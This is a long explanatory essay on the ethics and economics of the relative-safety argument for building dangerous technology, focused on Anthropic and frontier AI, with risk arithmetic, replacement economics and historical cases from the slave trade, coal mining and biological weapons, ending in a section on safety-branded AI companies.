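# Whether a developer's relative safety can justify building a dangerous technology

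## The argument and the comparison of risks behind it

The relative-safety argument is that a developer may build a dangerous technology because others would otherwise build it less safely. The developer can be a company, a laboratory or a government. People who use the argument concede that the technology is dangerous, but claim that it will exist whatever they do and that the world will be safer if they are among those who make it. Versions of the argument appear in disputes over weapons, fossil fuels and, most openly at present, artificial intelligence (AI).

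In AI, the dispute concerns frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable systems of their time, and above all Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) warns that people may build a system that is far more competent than human experts and has goals that conflict with human interests, and that nobody yet knows how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably. Evan Hubinger leads the company's work on alignment science, the study of whether AI systems have the aims their makers intend. According to a Bloomberg Opinion column that Mint carried in September 2026, he puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Anthropic still builds frontier systems, and it justifies doing so with a form of the relative-safety argument.

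### The argument in steps

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. If this developer abstains, others will build the technology anyway.
2. This developer would build it more safely than they would.
3. So its building lowers the risk that everyone faces.
4. So it may build.

Whether others will build the technology, and whether this developer is more careful than they are, are factual questions, but they are hard to answer because both depend on what people would do in circumstances that may never arise. Even if the answer to both is yes, it does not follow that the developer lowers the risk by building. It does so only to the extent that its work replaces careless work or makes careless developers more careful. If its product is merely added to its rivals' products, people face the risks from both.

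The conclusion that a developer may build a dangerous technology is a moral one, so it does not follow from facts about risk alone. It also requires a moral premise, such as that one may always do whatever makes the outcome better. Philosophers have long disputed that premise, often by discussing Bernard Williams's case of George, a chemist who can take a job in weapons research. If he declines, a more zealous man will take it.

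The replacement is what others would build if this developer abstained. It is full if they would build as much and as soon, partial if they would build less, and delayed if they would build later. The baseline is the situation to which we compare the developer's conduct. Defenders of the argument use a baseline in which this developer abstains and the replacement goes ahead.

A weaker form of the argument is familiar from the arms trade. On 25 July 2002 Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, said that the country could stop its defence industry if it wished, but that the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". *If I don’t do it somebody else will*, a short Butterflies and Wheels essay that rejects this reasoning, opens with the remark and credits it to The Mirror. Blair claimed that other suppliers would replace British firms, but not that British firms chose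 their customers more carefully. If the replacement were complete and the new suppliers took equal care, his argument would show at most that British exports make no difference to the people affected by them. Someone who uses the relative-safety argument has more to prove, because they claim that their involvement improves the outcome.

Consequentialists usually judge an act against the alternatives open to the agent, so if every alternative puts the same arms in the same hands, the act is no worse than the rest. Butterflies and Wheels overlooks this when it argues that even moral theories concerned only with consequences cannot support Blair's defence, because on such theories an act with bad consequences is wrong whatever other people would have done. Its point about motive is stronger. People mostly use this defence when they have something to gain from the act or something to lose by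 giving it up. That does not make the defence false, but it is a good reason to check the factual claims more carefully when the person making them stands to profit.

### Anthropic's statements of it

In March 2023 Anthropic gave a chiefly scientific reason for building frontier models, arguing that useful safety research has to work on them. Some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, and some promising safety techniques work only on large models. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to show it. Using another company's model through a paid interface is not enough, since much of the research involves looking inside a model and retraining it.

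The company admitted that research motivated by safety might speed up the deployment of dangerous systems, but that too much caution might leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. It had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and begun to deploy it only when the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed.

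Careless rivals play only a small part in this reasoning, but it still assumes that others will build frontier models anyway. If nobody else would, a company that trained them would be creating the hazard it wanted to study. The essay makes this assumption when it says that Anthropic might prefer a transition that took centuries, but has to "prepare for the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for".

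By 2026 rivals had become central to the argument. *Claude’s Constitution*, a document of that year about the character and values that Anthropic wants its models to have, describes the company's position as a "calculated bet". "If powerful AI is coming regardless", the company believes, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. This is close to the numbered argument, but Anthropic offers no evidence at that point that powerful AI is coming regardless. It refers the reader to the 2023 essay, where the main reason for building was a different one. Near the end of the constitution, Anthropic restates the bet without the condition, saying that it is better to take part in AI development and try to shape it than to abstain. It also argues that commercial success pays for research on frontier models and gives the company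 more influence over policy and industry norms.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in June 2026, is about AI systems that might design their own successors. They write that an effective slowdown would probably be good, but one that "lets the least cautious actors catch up" could leave everyone less safe. A single company could pause immediately, but they think this would achieve much less than a joint pause, because it would change who leads without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. The choice here is whether a company already near the front should stop, rather than whether to join a race, and that difference affects the comparison of risks.

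Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave another version of the argument in a reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* in October 2026. Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which the company raises standards across the industry by showing that the technology can be built responsibly. He writes that the forces behind this are "hugely more effective" when the company applying them is at the frontier. Calvin had complained about a comment from the company that "you can't do safety from second place". In thezvi's summary, Amodei accepted that this comment was among the things Anthropic could have handled better.

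A careful developer can do good in two ways. It can build the most important system first, and make it safer than its rivals would. Or it can influence what its rivals do, through research they copy, through example, or through laws it helps to pass. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique on the web forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) accepts that commercial success is extremely useful for affecting policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. CA23 still judges the strategy deeply flawed.

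### The relative and the absolute question

The relative question is whether it is better for this developer to build the technology too, given that others will. The absolute question is whether anyone should build it at all.

The relative question is about one developer's choice, with everyone else's conduct held fixed, while the absolute question holds nobody's conduct fixed. The two questions can have different answers. Suppose ten companies plan to mine above a town's water supply, and one of them lines its pits better than the other nine. It may well be better for the careful company to take one of the ten plots than for a tenth careless company to take it, but it may also be true that nobody should mine there.

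On the absolute question, Anthropic's statements are more pessimistic than its conduct might suggest. The 2023 essay describes scenarios ranging from one in which safety is easy to one in which it is essentially unsolvable. In the unsolvable case, Anthropic wrote, "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems", and its job would be to gather the evidence and warn the world's institutions so that they could stop such systems from being built. The company added that such a world might look like a safe one until very powerful systems exist, so people should act as if they may be in it unless they have sufficient evidence that they are not.

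Anthropic makes similar but milder points in later documents. It says in the constitution that a "wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably be developing AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. In June 2026, it said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same in a way outsiders could verify.

A company can consistently think that the world should go more slowly and that, since the world will not, the company should take part. But a good answer to the relative question does not answer the absolute one. If a critic says that nobody should run a large risk of killing everyone, a company does not meet the objection by saying that another company would run a larger risk, because the critic objects to that company too.

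The columnist in Mint goes further and calls Anthropic's reasoning circular and unfalsifiable, concluding that if moving cautiously is more dangerous than moving fast, perhaps nothing can make the company stop. Whether this criticism is fair depends on whether the relative-safety argument can fail on its own terms, and a little arithmetic is enough to identify conditions under which it does.

### The risk if the developer abstains, and if it joins

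Suppose that what matters is who builds the technology first. Let *q* be the chance that anyone builds it if the careful developer abstains, and *b* the chance of catastrophe if a rival does. Then:

Risk if the developer abstains = *q* × *b*

If the careful developer joins, there are two ways for things to go badly. Let *w* be its chance of being first, given that somebody builds, and *a* the chance of catastrophe if it is. Its arrival may also change how likely the technology is and how carefully the rivals work, so let *q*′ and *b*′ be the values of *q* and *b* once it has joined. Then:

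Risk if the developer joins = *q*′ × [*w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *b*′]

The numbers in this example come from an online exchange about Anthropic. A participant asked what would follow if someone at the company put the chance of doom at 15% if Anthropic builds artificial general intelligence and 30% if another company does. The figures were hypothetical, and Anthropic has not endorsed them. A second participant objected that the comparison left out the chance that Anthropic gets there first, and the first conceded that the net effect is certainly not the difference between the two numbers. The formula accounts for that chance. Let *a* be 15% and *b* 30%, and suppose, for illustration, that the careful developer has a 30% chance of being first. Suppose also that, whether or not the careful developer takes part, somebody is certain to build the technology and the rivals behave the same way.

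If the developer abstains, the risk is 30%. If it joins, the risk is 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 30% = 25.5%.

On these assumptions, joining helps, but by much less than one would guess from "our system is half as dangerous as theirs". That comparison applies only if the careful developer wins, and a developer that joins the race will lose seven times in ten. Showing that the outcome is safer if the developer wins, which depends only on *a* and *b*, therefore doesn't show that joining makes it safer, which depends on all six quantities.

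The assumption that the rivals behave as before carries a lot of weight. With building certain in either case, joining lowers the risk only if

*w* × (*b* − *a*) > (1 − *w*) × (*b*′ − *b*).

The left side is the gain from sometimes winning, and the right side is the loss from making the rivals more dangerous, which counts whenever one of them wins. In the example, the gain is 4.5 points. The loss equals the gain once the rivals' risk has risen by 6.4 points, so joining raises the overall risk if *b*′ exceeds about 36%. An entrant might raise its rivals' risk by drawing away their customers, for example, so that they cut their testing short to keep up.

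The other assumption was that somebody would build the technology even if the careful developer abstained. But a prominent refusal might have led governments or other companies to hold back. If abstaining had lowered *q*, the probability that somebody else builds it, below 85%, the risk without the careful developer would have been below 25.5%, and joining would have been the more dangerous choice.

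Both thresholds depend heavily on the developer's chance of being first. Here *a* and *b* stay at 15% and 30%, and each threshold is calculated as if nothing else changes.

| Chance of being first | Risk after joining | Joining raises the risk if *b*′ is above | …or if abstaining would have cut *q* below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.5% | 31.7% | 95% |
| 30% | 25.5% | 36.4% | 85% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 45% | 75% |

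If a developer has a one-in-ten chance, a slight increase in its rivals' haste cancels the benefit of its own care. A careful company therefore has a reason either to be a strong contender or to stay out. Once it is in, it also has a reason to move faster, which may be what raises *b*′.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose that joining raises the rivals' risk from 30% to 33%, that competition lowers the careful developer's own standards so that *a* rises from 15% to 18%, and that abstaining would have left a 5% chance of nobody building. None of these changes alone would come close to cancelling the benefit of joining, but together they make the risk 28.5% whether or not the developer joins.

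This partly answers the charge that the reasoning is unfalsifiable, because one can write down definite conditions under which the argument fails. In practice, though, the columnist in Mint has a point. Only one of the two worlds ever comes about, so nobody will observe both *q* and *q*′, or both *b* and *b*′, and the developer is usually the one who estimates *a*.

### What the simple version leaves out

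The rivals' risk can also go down, as in Amodei's race to the top. If a careful developer's example, research and lobbying bring *b*′ from 30% to 25%, the risk after joining is 22%. Part of that benefit does not depend on winning, since a developer with no chance of being first would still have cut the risk from 30% to 25%. It could do this without being safer than its rivals.

The case from influence is therefore separate from the case from winning, and each needs its own evidence. If "you can't do safety from second place" were true, a developer that lost would contribute little, *b*′ would be no lower than *b*, and the whole case would rest on the chance of winning.

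The figure for *a* may also depend on how long the developer can pause. CA23 interprets Anthropic's conduct as a plan to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. It also predicts that, as things stand, the lead will be under a month. If a developer's 15% depends on a long pause before the last and most dangerous steps, and the lead is too short to allow one, then 15% is too low. With *a* at 25%, the risk after joining is 28.5%, and most of the benefit of joining is gone.

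The argument also assumes that only the first builder matters. Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, told Mint's columnist why some people think so: a system that can improve itself might make such a leap that the first one "might be the last". Masad doubts that the leap is as real as they think. If it is not, other companies will build their own systems soon after the careful developer does, and those systems will bring their own risks. For the formula to hold, *a* has to cover everything that can go wrong after the careful developer comes first, including its rivals' later accidents. Suppose the developer's own system carries a 15% risk and, if all goes well with it, later systems carry a further 10%. Then *a* is 23.5%, and joining lowers the overall risk only to about 28%, if the 30% for the rivals already includes everything that follows a rival's success.

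Finally, the baseline changes once a developer has joined. Suppose its entry hurried everyone, raising the rivals' risk from 30% to 38%. With the developer in the race, the risk is now about 31%, so by its own arithmetic it should have stayed out and left the risk at 30%. But if the rivals would keep up the faster pace without it, because they have already raised the money and learned what works, leaving now would put the risk at 38%, and the developer does better to stay. *When AI builds itself* argues against a lone pause by a company in this position. Even if that argument is sound, it does not show that founding the company made anyone safer.

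### A lower risk that is still large

In the simple case, where everything goes as the developer hopes, joining lowers the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 25.5%, so 85% of the original risk remains. Of the 25.5 percentage points, 21 come from rivals who win anyway. The other 4.5 come from the careful developer itself, which would have caused no catastrophe if it had abstained.

On the relative question, joining is better than abstaining because it lowers the risk from 30% to 25.5%. For the absolute question, the comparison is with a world where nobody builds the technology and it poses no risk. A single company may be unable to bring about that world, and people in it would go without whatever good the technology might do. Still, the fact that joining lowers the risk by 4.5 percentage points doesn't show whether anyone should run a 25.5% risk.

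The two comparisons can also lead to opposite verdicts on the same company, because a developer can be better than its rivals and still do more harm than good. In another online discussion, someone asked how the leading AI companies compare on a scale of influence on the future per dollar spent. One participant's median guess was that if an average company scores −100, Anthropic scores −75. The participant thought that a superintelligent system under Anthropic's control was a bit less likely to kill everyone than one under anybody else's, but that the company made things worse on balance by adding to the competition. These scores are one person's guesses, and nobody has measured these effects.

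Which of those matters depends on whether Anthropic's spending replaces other companies' spending. The world gains 25 points for each dollar Anthropic spends that an average company would otherwise have spent, and loses 75 for each dollar that is wholly additional. Anthropic's spending therefore does good only if each dollar displaces more than 75 cents of spending elsewhere. Someone could accept the ranking and still think the company should never have started, because they believe each dollar displaces only 50 cents.

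The formula can produce the same verdict. Suppose the careful developer's risk is 27% and its rivals' is 30%, but its entry pushes theirs up to 33%. It is the safest developer in the race, yet by joining it has raised the overall risk from 30% to about 31%. The same commenter thought there was a significant but less than even chance that Anthropic had the worst actual consequences of the companies, because its visible concern for safety might reassure people enough to keep good regulation from passing.

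## Whether someone else would build the technology anyway

The first premise of the relative-safety argument is a forecast of what others would do if one developer abstained, and this forecast is usually too vague to check. "Someone will build it" leaves out who, how much, and when.

### Full, partial and delayed replacement

Suppose an arms maker turns down an order for 10,000 rifles. If a rival delivers 10,000 by the same date, the replacement is full, and the refusal makes no difference to the people who will face those rifles. If the rival charges more and the buyer settles for 6,000, the replacement is partial. If the rival first has to build a factory and delivers all 10,000 two years later, the replacement is delayed. Someone else supplies rifles in all three cases, but only full replacement makes the refusal pointless.

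Delay is easy to overlook, because almost any forecast that someone else will build a technology comes true over a long enough period. Suppose that each year a careful developer stays out, there is a 20% chance that someone else builds it. The chance that someone has built it is 89% within ten years and nearly 99% within twenty, so it is fair to say that someone will, even though the average wait is five years.

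The value of a five-year delay depends on how people use the time. In the earlier example, the developer's rivals carry a 30% risk of catastrophe, and its entry lowers the overall risk to 25.5%. Suppose that without its entry the rivals would have built the technology later, and that the extra years of safety research and lawmaking would have cut their risk to 25%. Abstaining would then have been slightly safer than joining, even though the rivals were certain to build the technology anyway.

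Delay can also do harm. It postpones any benefits of the technology and may give less careful builders time to catch up, which Anthropic fears would happen if one developer paused alone. But someone who argues only that the technology is inevitable hasn't made these further claims about how people would use the time.

### How much of a withheld commodity others replace

For a commodity such as oil or coal, economists have a simple way to estimate replacement. When one producer withholds a unit, the price rises a little. Other producers respond by selling more, and buyers respond by using less. Between them the two responses have to make up the missing unit, and the split depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which buyers change their purchases when the price changes by 1%, and the elasticity of supply is the percentage by which producers change their output.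 Leaving out the minus sign on demand:

Share never replaced = demand elasticity ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

With a demand elasticity of 0.2 and a supply elasticity of 0.3, a 1% rise in price cuts consumption by 0.2% and raises other producers' output by 0.3%. So other producers replace only 60% of what one producer withholds, and buyers go without the rest. They would replace all of it only if price didn't affect how much buyers consume, or if they could expand without limit at no extra cost per unit, and real markets rarely meet either condition.

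The formula can also be used to test a producer that claims to be cleaner than its rivals. If 40% of its output would not be replaced, each unit it sells displaces only 0.6 of a unit from them. It therefore lowers total pollution only if each of its units pollutes less than 60% as much as one of theirs. A producer 30% cleaner than everyone else would increase total pollution, although it could truthfully say that anyone who took its place would be dirtier.

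Erickson and Lazarus (2014), in *Impact of the Keystone XL pipeline on global oil markets*, applied this kind of model to a proposed pipeline for crude from the Canadian oil sands. They found that each extra barrel produced would raise world consumption by about 0.6 barrels and displace only 0.4 barrels from elsewhere. Their central elasticities, given in *A critique of our Keystone paper is probably not precisely correct, either* (2014), were 0.2 for demand and 0.13 for supply, so the formula gives 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.13), or about 0.6.

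One estimate of the Keystone XL pipeline's effect on emissions ranges from almost nothing to 110 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. The US State Department had estimated 1 to 27 million tonnes, but Davis (2014) points out in *Keystone XL, global oil supplies, and climate implications of fossil fuel infrastructure* that it had not counted the pipeline's effect on the world oil market.

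The low end of their range comes from a different kind of replacement. If trains would have carried the same crude anyway, the pipeline adds no production and doesn't change the world price. Another economist, Andrew Leach, assumed that rail could fully replace the pipeline and concluded that the pipeline's effect would be close to zero. Lazarus and Erickson reply that one hardly needs a model under this assumption, which is fair because full replacement already implies that result.

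Their own figure also depends heavily on which point of the oil supply curve one picks, as Michael Levi, a critic of the paper, objected. The two researchers accept that if oil cost $65 to $75 a barrel rather than about $100, the supply elasticity would be nearer 0.85 than 0.13. The share of withheld oil that other producers do not replace would then fall from about 60% to 19%, and the upper estimate of emissions from 110 million tonnes to 54 million. Emissions fall proportionally less than the share does, probably because crude from the oil sands causes more emissions per barrel than the oil it displaces. The estimate is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or more, but neither version supports the idea that withholding oil achieves nothing.

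### The Rocky Hill coal mine

In 2019 a court had to decide how much weight to give a claim of inevitability. Gloucester Resources wanted to open a mine at Rocky Hill in New South Wales to produce coking coal, which steelmakers use to turn iron ore into iron. The state's planning commission had refused permission, and the company appealed. Walker (2019), in *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning*, explains that the judge had to decide on the merits whether the mine should go ahead, whereas many leading climate cases only review whether someone else's decision was lawful.

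The company's economist, Brian Fisher, argued that if Australian mines did not meet the demand for coking coal, investors would open mines in countries such as India and Indonesia. He also made a form of the relative-safety argument, saying that emissions might rise if the mining moved abroad because Australian mines operate to some of the highest environmental standards in the world.

The NSW Land and Environment Court (2019) rejected both points. Its chief judge, Brian Preston, saw "no inevitability" that a developing country would approve a new mine because Australia had refused one. India had already taxed coal, and poorer countries might follow a rich country's lead. The company also had not shown how demand, supply and price differences would affect other mines' ability to fill the gap, and he would not assume that they would fill it without such evidence. He relied partly on a 2017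 American case in which a federal agency had assumed that, if it refused to lease land for coal mining, buyers would get just as much coal elsewhere. The appeals court called this assumption irrational because it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand.

Preston's answer to the point about standards is in tension with the rest of his reasoning. He noted that experts on both sides agreed that other Australian mines, already open or approved, could meet the demand. That is a good reply to the fear that mining would move to dirtier places, but with it he also concedes much of the claim that somebody else would supply the coal. If those mines would produce more because Rocky Hill did not open, refusing it would prevent fewer emissions than its coal would have caused. Yet he still found that refusal would prevent "a meaningful amount" of emissions.

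Fisher stressed that steelmakers have few substitutes for coking coal. If so, their demand barely responds to price, and by the formula other mines would replace nearly all the withheld coal. Tim Buckley, an analyst who testified for the mine's opponents, expected new steelmaking methods to reduce the need for coking coal, and cited an international scenario in which demand for it falls by 39% between 2016 and 2040. The judge accepted that steelmakers would still need coking coal during the life of the mine, but did not estimate how much of the withheld coal other mines would replace. He did not need to, because he held that the mine's planning, visual and social impacts were enough to refuse it.

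He also wrote that an unacceptable impact does not become acceptable because a hypothetical alternative might cause the same one. This objection is a moral claim about what replacement could justify, so it would hold even if the company had proved that other mines would open.

### An invention needs to be made only once

The formula does not carry over directly from coal to new technology. Coal is used up when it is burned, but once one group has worked out how to make a new weapon or a new kind of AI system, other groups can copy it for much less than the first group spent. A discovery also cannot be partly replaced, as when a market replaces 60% of a quantity of coal.

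The claim of inevitability gets some support from the fact that a single determined builder anywhere can undo everyone else's restraint. Such a builder is more likely to appear over a longer period, so the useful question about an invention is how long abstaining would delay it.

A company that demonstrates a new invention may lead rivals to build what they would otherwise have left alone, because it proves that the invention is possible and worth paying for. This weakens the claim that someone else would have built it anyway. A new coal mine, by contrast, lowers the price of coal, which discourages rivals a little and displaces some of the coal they would have dug.

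Some inputs to AI development behave like commodities. Large models need chips, electricity and skilled engineers, all of which are scarce. If one company buys fewer chips, the price falls, and its rivals buy some of what it left but probably not all. The movement of engineers is harder to trace. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticises the habit of comparing a worker with the one person who would otherwise take the job. That person would leave another job empty, which somebody else would fill, and so on. Similarly, if a company closed, some of its researchers would go to rivals and some to other work, and the effect of closing would depend on where they all ended up.

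### The slave trade debate of 1792

Politicians argued about replacement long before economists could estimate it. On 2 April 1792, William Wilberforce moved a resolution in the House of Commons to end Britain's part in the Atlantic slave trade. William Pitt, the prime minister, supported it and answered the objection that abolition would achieve little because the French and the Dutch would continue the trade.

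In much of his answer, Pitt questioned whether other countries had the means to take over Britain's trade. France's colony of St Domingo, now Haiti, had taken three quarters of the slaves the French colonies needed, and it was in revolt, so France was unlikely to expand its trade. That left the Portuguese, the Dutch and the Spanish. British ships carried slaves for all the other European powers, and to replace them those powers would have to find the money to buy another 30,000 or 40,000 people. Pitt put the capital needed at no less than £1.5 million to £2 million, based on a price of £40 or £50 per person, and asked which other branch of their commerce would supply it.

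He also argued that Britain's conduct would influence other nations. No country was more deeply involved in the trade, and if Parliament kept it going after examining the evidence, every other government could cite that decision as a reason to do the same. If each nation waited for the others to stop, he asked, how would the evil ever end? He didn't claim to be certain that others would stop, and he thought Britain should give up the trade even if they didn't. But he put the burden of proof on his opponents, saying of their argument that "we ought to be extremely sure indeed of the assumption on which it ...".

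The House voted by 230 to 85 for gradual abolition, and Parliament did not outlaw the trade until 1807. Portuguese, Brazilian and Spanish traders found the capital that Pitt thought they lacked and went on carrying captives to Brazil and Cuba in great numbers, and the Atlantic trade lasted into the 1860s. So his opponents were right that others would fill part of the gap, but they were wrong to treat other nations' conduct as fixed. Britain spent the following decades pressing those nations to stop, with treaties and naval patrols, and it could hardly have done so while its own merchants were still in the business.

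### The renunciation of biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. In 1972 the two countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. It took effect in 1975.

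The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention from the start. During the 1970s it secretly enlarged its biological weapons programme, much of it behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Russian government admitted to the programme only in 1992.

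People who think restraint is futile can reasonably cite this history, since the United States stopped and the Soviet Union did not, despite the treaty. But the Soviet programme probably did not replace the American one. Soviet scientists had worked on such weapons since the 1920s, alongside the American programme for much of that time, and nothing suggests that they would have done less if the Americans had continued. Ken Alibek, a senior manager at Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992, later recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. If that was typical, Soviet scientists thought they were still racing the Americans, and a continuing American programme would have given them more reason to go on.

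The episode therefore supports the narrower conclusion that others may ignore an abstention they cannot verify. The United States also gave up little, because it had nuclear weapons and expected biological ones to have little military use. A company that abandons a profitable technology gives up much more and leaves its rivals more to gain.

### How fast AI companies catch up

Researchers now measure how soon rivals match a new AI capability. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and uses it to compare closed models, which their makers control, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. It had earlier measured a lag of three months, and its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*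 (2026), reports that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025.

The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities, as of October 2026, and about seven months for a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. The lag between American and Chinese models is similar. From 2023 to about the end of 2025, every model at the frontier of the index came from the United States, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

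The lead among top AI models now changes hands quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed first for about a year. Since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, and the median model has kept it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which reports Epoch's figures. These figures track models, so they would count a company overtaking its own model as a change, and the median company may hold the lead for longer.

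This is good evidence that a company already at the frontier would be replaced quickly. If Anthropic withdrew its best model tomorrow, its customers could probably find one about as capable within months, perhaps immediately. When others have matched a capability or are about to, a developer that abstains from it delays its availability very little.

The lag between a leader and its followers is much weaker evidence about what would have happened if the leader had never existed. It measures how long followers take when they have a leader to follow. They know that the capability is possible, which spares them from spending money on approaches that may lead nowhere. They can read the leader's papers, hire its staff and train their own systems on its models' answers. They can raise money more easily because investors have seen the product sell. Without the leader, they would have none of this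 help, so a follower that took four months to catch up might have needed four years to get there alone, or only five months, and the lag is compatible with both.

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and other companies soon released their own. Since then, Epoch AI finds, the frontier of its index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. Several laboratories may already have been close to the method when OpenAI published first, in which case OpenAI's abstention would have changed little. Or the others may have invested heavily only after they saw it work, in which case its abstention might have held back the whole field for some time. The speed of the imitation doesn't settle which explanation is right. Nor does the faster rise in the index, because other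 things changed in the same period.

If several companies stopped together, the delay could be much longer than the sum of the delays from each stopping alone. Suppose three companies lead the field, and the next large advance would come two months later if any one of them stopped. If all three stopped, it might come five years later rather than six months, because one company's absence matters little only while the other two continue. One participant in an online argument about Anthropic guessed that a joint halt by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would delay human-level AI by five to ten years. Nobody has measured this. The Chinese and open-weight models a few months behind are a reason to guess lower, although their developers have been following the three leaders and might progress more slowly without them.

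Each of the three companies could then truthfully say that the technology is coming regardless of what that company does, but whether it comes still depends on what all three do together. Anthropic seems to accept this distinction, since it has said it expects to slow down if the others verifiably do the same. Pitt made much the same point about the European powers, each of which could give the others' trade as its reason for continuing.

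### Evidence that would support the forecast

A forecast that others will build the technology should name the likely builders and give a rough date and scale, because "it's coming anyway" is too vague to investigate or prove wrong. A developer could say, for example, "Without us, one of these four companies would have a system this capable within a year."

The best support for the claim that someone else would have built the technology anyway would be proof of independent work. If a second group had reached the same result, or committed the money and staff to pursue it, before hearing of the first group's work, then the technology would probably have arrived only a little later without the first group. Dated research records and budget decisions can show this, but sales and test scores from after the first group's announcement cannot, because the second group would have seen the announcement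 by then.

The supposed replacements also need the means to build the technology. Pitt was right to ask where the capital would come from, although he underestimated his rivals. For AI, the question is whether anyone else could get the chips, power and engineers in time. A shortage of any of them would delay the replacement, and export controls or other laws might lengthen the delay.

When a company pauses a project or withholds a model, its rivals may carry on as planned, speed up to take its customers, or become more cautious, and governments may also act. Each case gives some evidence of how others respond to restraint, but a short pause by one firm is a poor guide to what would happen if several firms refused permanently.

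Insiders' confidence that a rival will build a technology is weaker evidence than it may seem. Many scientists joined the American atomic bomb project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first, but Germany never came close. Those who expected a Soviet hydrogen bomb were right. Both groups were well informed and sincere, but they were forecasting a rival's secret plans, which may depend on what the rival thinks the other side is doing. Evidence from before a developer enters the field is therefore more useful than evidence from afterwards, when its rivals' plans are already partly a response to it.

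## Whether the developer is safer than its rivals, and who can judge

The second premise of the relative-safety argument is that this developer would build the technology more safely than its rivals. In the formula for the risk after joining, this means that *a*, the chance of catastrophe if the careful developer comes first, is lower than *b*, the chance if a rival does. Nobody can measure either number, because the catastrophe hasn't happened and might happen only once. People who call a developer safer therefore rely on indirect evidence, and they often mean different things by "safer".

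### Intentions, practices and outcomes

A developer has safer intentions if its leaders and staff care more about avoiding harm. It has safer practices if it tests more thoroughly, guards its models better and holds back more when in doubt. It has safer outcomes if its products cause less harm. The argument for building the technology requires safer outcomes, because good intentions help only if they lead to practices that reduce harm.

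Even some of Anthropic's critics accept that its intentions are good. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, of spreading fear to win favourable regulation. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Liron Shapira, a commentator who calls the company's mission hypocritical, agreed that its employees are genuinely worried.

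Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff have not taken in what is at stake for civilisation (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's staff understand the risks well, he wrote, but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe that no rival will be as responsible.

Fear of a catastrophe doesn't always make a developer slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two competitors in a race where the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe ruins both, whoever causes it. The catastrophe counts equally against deploying now and against waiting, since the other competitor may cause it anyway, so it doesn't affect the choice. Both deploy too early, however terrible the catastrophe would be. Tan's competitors are equally dangerous.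 If one believed the other was more dangerous, it would have a further reason to go first, so a sincere belief in one's own relative safety could speed up the race. The result depends on the race having already begun. Tan notes that in an earlier model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, competitors who haven't started can end up holding back if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first.

A company's practices are easier to check than its intentions. Outsiders can see which requests its products refuse, how long it holds a model back and which laws it supports, although they see much less of what it does with models before release. But a company's practices can improve while outcomes get worse, if the technology becomes dangerous faster than the precautions improve. In a September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic said its 2025 models had been well below the level at which they could meaningfully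 help a skilled person do dangerous biological research. It had since strengthened its safeguards, but it wrote of its current models that "we cannot make that same assurance", as WHDH reported in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*.

Whether a developer is safer than its rivals also depends on which harms are counted. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, says that Anthropic has always concentrated on possible future catastrophes and neglected the harm that existing chatbots do through ordinary errors. Criminals have used Claude in fraud schemes and to steal Mexican government data. A company could be better than its rivals at preventing catastrophe but no better at preventing fraud. That would be enough for the argument that joining lowers the risk of catastrophe, but not for calling the company safer in general.

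### Companies founded as the safer alternative

Since 2015, the founders of at least four AI companies have presented their companies as safer or more responsible than those that already existed.

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a nonprofit structure, so that the technology would belong to the world, and said the project would support regulation. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, which the two men founded with others in December 2015. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to human-level AI before it did.

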